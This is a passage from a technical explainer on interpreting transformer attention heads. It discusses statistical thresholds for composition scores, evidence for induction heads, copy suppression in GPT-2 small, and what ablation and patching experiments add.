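An analyst who samples the null distribution needs at least that many draws per pair, because the number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. The analyst can avoid most of this work by drawing a thousand values for every pair and continuing only with pairs whose scores few or none of those draws reach. Simulating one pair 570,000 times from its singular values takes about 2.3 billion random numbers, which a modern computer can generate in seconds to minutes.

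The 28,512 scores come from only 144 heads, so they are far from independent. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it can be stricter than necessary. An alternative is to generate whole random models, record the highest composition score in each, and compare the trained model's scores with those maxima. Nineteen random models are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20. This method works well for Gaussian heads, whose pairs all have the same null distribution. In a rotation null, the highest scores would mostly come from the heads with the most uneven singular values, so each pair needs its own null distribution.

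### Why a significant composition score can mean little

The random model affects the threshold far more than the number of tests does:

| Random pair used for comparison | Score needed after correcting for 28,512 tests | Multiple of the random mean, 0.036 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian heads of size 64 | 0.038 | 1.06 |
| heads with 5 equal singular values | 0.061 | 1.7 |
| heads with one singular value seven times as large as the other 63 | 0.082 | 2.3 |
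| heads with only one nonzero singular value | 0.17 | 4.8 |

By comparison, an analyst who tried 12 combinations of settings and corrected for all of them would raise the Gaussian threshold only from 4.6 to 5.1 standard deviations, which is still a score of about 0.038. A pair that scores 0.054 is well above the first threshold but below the other three. If both its heads had five equal singular values, about 11 of the 28,512 tests would give a score that high by chance.

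Under the Gaussian null, even very small departures from randomness can be statistically significant, because the squared score of a random pair is in effect an average over some 3,000 squared cosines and so varies little by chance. For example, if the earlier head's inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a pair at the threshold of 0.038 is one where the average squared length of the later head's response is only about 11 per cent higher for the earlier head's output than for random vectors of the same size.

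Such departures from the baseline are also easy to find, because nobody expects a trained head to use random directions. If a shared coordinate held 2 per cent of every head's squared weight, most pairs of heads in the model would be significant even after the strictest correction, even if no pair had a connection of its own.

A claim about a particular pair therefore has to rest on two other numbers, the effect size and the pair's rank among trained pairs. The effect size is the score's ratio to the random mean, considered along with the highest score that the two heads' singular values allow. The ranking should preferably use trained pairs at similar depths, which share whatever effects training has on every head. It can't replace the comparison with random weights, because some pair ranks first even in an untrained model. A score of 0.11 that is three times the random mean, close to its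 maximum of 0.125 and among the ten highest of 9,504 would be good evidence of an unusual connection, while a score of 0.038 in the middle of the ranking would not, regardless of its p-value.

### Selection and the induction-head check

Selecting heads by a score and then presenting the same score as evidence is circular, because the highest score among many random pairs is also well above the mean. If all heads had only one nonzero singular value, the highest of 28,512 random composition scores would be around 0.15, four times the mean (own calculation, treating the scores as independent).

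Researchers who study behaviour usually avoid selection bias by selecting on one set of data and testing on another. A trained model has only one set of weights, so an analyst needs evidence that the selection didn't already determine, such as a different score, a model trained from another seed, or the head's behaviour on text.

Elhage and colleagues used a different score, based on eigenvalues. They had noticed the induction heads in their two-layer model because these heads had high K-composition with a previous-token head. Their explanation of how the heads work predicts that the K-composition term matches equal tokens and the full OV circuit copies the attended token, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted the heads by these two eigenvalue scores, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

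They considered whether this was circular, since they had selected the heads partly for the K-composition term they were now examining. They argued that a large K-composition term need not be positive, and that the selection did not favour positive OV circuits.

A sign-flip argument supports them (own calculation). Negating the later head's W_Q reverses the sign of the K-composition term's eigenvalue score but doesn't change the term's norm. Negating the later head's W_O reverses the sign of that head's copying score and doesn't change its K-composition. Among random heads with any given K-composition, each sign is therefore positive half the time, independently of the other. Three selected heads would have all six signs positive by chance 1 time in 64. This holds for any embeddings, even ones that make the null distributions very wide.

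The argument still holds despite the error in the composition diagram that singled out these heads. The diagram mistakenly used the norm of a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the K-composition term without embeddings. For heads of size 1, this norm is the absolute value of the only eigenvalue. Selecting by it therefore favoured heads with large eigenvalues much more directly than the intended score would have, but did not determine their signs (own calculation). A dominant eigenvalue pushes the eigenvalue score towards +1 or −1, so the agreement in sign is safer evidence than the extreme values.

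The combination is stronger evidence than either score alone. High K-composition shows that a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output, but the later head could use that output to avoid matching tokens. High copying scores are common, as in the one-layer model, and don't show where a head attends. The proposed mechanism requires a strong connection, a positive sign in the QK term and a positive sign in the OV circuit, and any of the three could have been absent.

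A search for K-composition can still miss induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that induction heads in GPT-2 can also form through a second mechanism. An earlier head attends to a previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there.

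### Measured copying

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour instead of weights, because eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. To measure copying, they run the model on 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They convert a head's output directly into logits with the unembedding matrix, subtract the mean and set the negative values to zero, so only increases count. The score compares the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sample. They rescale it to run from −1 to 1 and average it over 10 samples.

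In small attention-only models, they plotted this measure against the eigenvalue copying score and reported that the two correlate well. They gave no correlation coefficient, so it isn't clear how many heads deviate or by how much. The two are also most likely to agree in models of this kind, where the only nonlinear steps are softmax and layer normalisation. The measure counts only the direct path to the logits, so it tests whether the eigenvalues summarise what the head writes when it attends to a token, but not whether the model relies on the head.

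The two scores have different neutral points. Random weights have an average eigenvalue score of zero. A head that raised the sampled tokens regardless of where it attended would probably have a measured score of about −0.85, because the attended token would receive only about a twenty-fifth of the total increase (own calculation from their description). A measured score of zero is therefore a sign of copying.

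A similar comparison for the QK side uses prefix matching as the behavioural measure. This is how much a head attends to the tokens that induction would predict when a sequence of 25 random tokens is repeated four times. The weight-based measure is the trace of a weighted sum of the K-composition terms with all earlier heads, where each term's weight is how consistently the earlier head attends to the previous token. These two measures also correlate well in the small attention-only models, again without a published coefficient.

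Unlike the copying score, this trace depends on the scale of the weights. Its curves bend visibly during training. The paper attributes the bend to a change in weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, and treats it as unrelated to the formation of induction heads.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* gives the most detailed comparison of weights and behaviour for a single head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely.

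The study used the weights alone to compute which logits the head would lower if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the 10 most suppressed. Chance would give 10 in 50,257, or 0.02 per cent (own calculation). The study then ran the model on web text and looked at every case where the head placed more than 10 per cent of its attention on a token. In 78.24 per cent of these cases, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed.

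The weights predicted the head's output on real text quite well. Part of the drop may come from how tokens are counted in the two figures. Each token in the vocabulary counts once in the first figure, but in the second it counts each time the head attends to it. The tokens that the head suppresses least include very common words such as "of", "the" and "in", so even occasional attention to them would lower the second figure.

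Counting only cases where the attended token was the most suppressed would have given a much lower figure of about 36 per cent (own calculation), because in 42.00 per cent of the cases it was among the 10 most suppressed but not first. When another token came first, it was usually a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons". A head like this suppresses groups of related tokens, which an eigenvalue score can detect more easily than a test that requires an exact match.

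The QK side was harder to predict. With idealised inputs, when the query was the direction that predicts a given token, that token's own key gave the highest attention score for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. In the running model, many of the vectors that L10H7 receives contain much more than the idealised part. The study reduced the key vectors to that part in cases where the head was especially useful. Attention to the most important tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09.

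To estimate how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, the study removed everything else the head does. It kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. The study then scored how closely the model's predictions matched the original ones, where 0 means removing the head's direct effect and 100 per cent means leaving it intact. The score was 76.9 per cent, or 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change in loss instead.

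These percentages should be compared with those of other heads rather than with zero. Each restriction, applied alone, preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 still had the highest figure when both applied, but its 76.9 per cent is less exceptional than a comparison with zero suggests. The restriction on attention also relied on the model's activations. A version that recalculated the attention using only the directions that predict each token preserved 25 per cent, or 61 per cent after the study included related words and fitted corrections for each token.

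### Why a high score can fail to predict behaviour

A head with a high copying score may still copy little in practice, most simply because it may rarely attend to the tokens it would copy. When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing, whatever its copying score. Similarly, L10H7 would suppress nearly any token it attended to, but it attends mainly to tokens that the model is already predicting.

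MLP layers can change what a head receives. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* deleted the token embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output, and the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later heads evidently get a token's identity from the MLP layer's output, so a copying score that uses the original embeddings tests these heads on an input they don't need. The direct path to the logits also omits any changes that later MLP layers can make to a head's output.

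The copying and composition scores ignore scale, so a head can have a perfect score and still have little influence. This happens when the head writes short vectors into a large residual stream, because layer normalisation rescales the whole stream.

A head may also do several unrelated things, and a single score averages over them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at how heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, behave on a wide range of text. One head, which earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line width, also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words. The head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, and they found this limit only by varying the year in a fixed sentence.

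Another of their heads shows that a real connection can be hard to see. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that position, and the later head tends to connect a place with one that doesn't belong with it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. This is K-composition with a negative sign, in which a match lowers attention. A composition score would not show the sign, and the attention pattern alone would suggest that the head responds to the word "a".

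### What ablation and patching add

Ablation sets a head's output to zero or to its average and measures how the model's predictions change. Patching replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt, and can do this for a single connection. Both test whether the model uses the head for a task, which no score computed from the weights can show.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the induction mechanism in two-layer attention-only models, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced heads' attention scores with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head these versions recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing for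 longer matches added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

Ablations need baselines as well. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines what can go wrong in GPT-2 small. A natural implementation zeroes a head's 64 channels after W_O has mixed all the heads. If the heads spread their outputs evenly, this removes about a twelfth of every head's output in the layer rather than one head's entire output (own calculation). The performance measure can also hide an effect. The model scored 0.0 per cent on an arithmetic task before any ablation, so its accuracy could not fall. The paper recommends checking the intervention, using a continuous measure that can still rise or fall, and comparing the head with random heads and heads from the same layer, on data not used to select the head.

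The choice of control heads affects the result of an ablation. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the causal importance of heads by patching, then removed them in order of importance. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the control condition, it fell to zero only after almost all heads had been removed. But the controls were the least important heads in the same layers, so the contrast is larger than it would be with randomly chosen heads.

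Random controls can overturn an interpretation. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-expression data, by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. Disrupting the attention of the top 5 or 10 heads left the model's ability to predict the effects of gene perturbations at 0.704 and 0.703, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but statistically significant drop (p < 10⁻⁸). The score came from attention patterns in a different kind of model, so this result is only a warning by analogy for weight-based scores.

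Removing a head can also improve performance. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns how active each head should be for a task and sorts heads into facilitating, irrelevant and interfering ones. Ablating the interfering heads raised the probability of the right answer. A head with a high copying score could fall into any of the three groups, depending on whether the task rewards copying.

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a head is unimportant, because other heads may compensate. *Copy Suppression* reports that when the three heads that copy names in the two-name task were removed, later heads partly made up for the loss. L10H7 and another suppressing head accounted for 39 per cent of this repair, because they had less copying left to suppress. Olsson and colleagues also point out that ablating a head with no meaningful role can still shift an MLP layer's inputs and disrupt its neurons.

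Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compared connection scores with causal effects across whole models. For attention, their score measures how much a component's output makes a later head's attention scores vary between positions. They added up each component's scores over all later heads, and separately over all later MLP layers. Then they removed the component's output from the inputs of those heads or MLP layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within layers, the rank correlation between the summed score and this worsening ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

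These scores use activations on real text, and they grow with the size of a component's output. The damage from removing the component also grows with that size, which probably explains part of the correlation. Composition scores divide out size, so they may predict damage less well. The totals also combine all later components, so the result doesn't validate scores for individual pairs.

Chen and colleagues traced individual connections on the two-name task by following each component's contribution back through the network. Components in the first layer contributed heavily whether or not the prompt contained the task. In layers 2 to 6, components of the known circuit appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often when the prompt did not contain the task. A large contribution was therefore not enough to identify the circuit without a matched prompt for comparison.

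Much less evidence of this kind exists for scores computed from weights alone. Merullo and colleagues, for example, ablated the components of only four inhibition heads.
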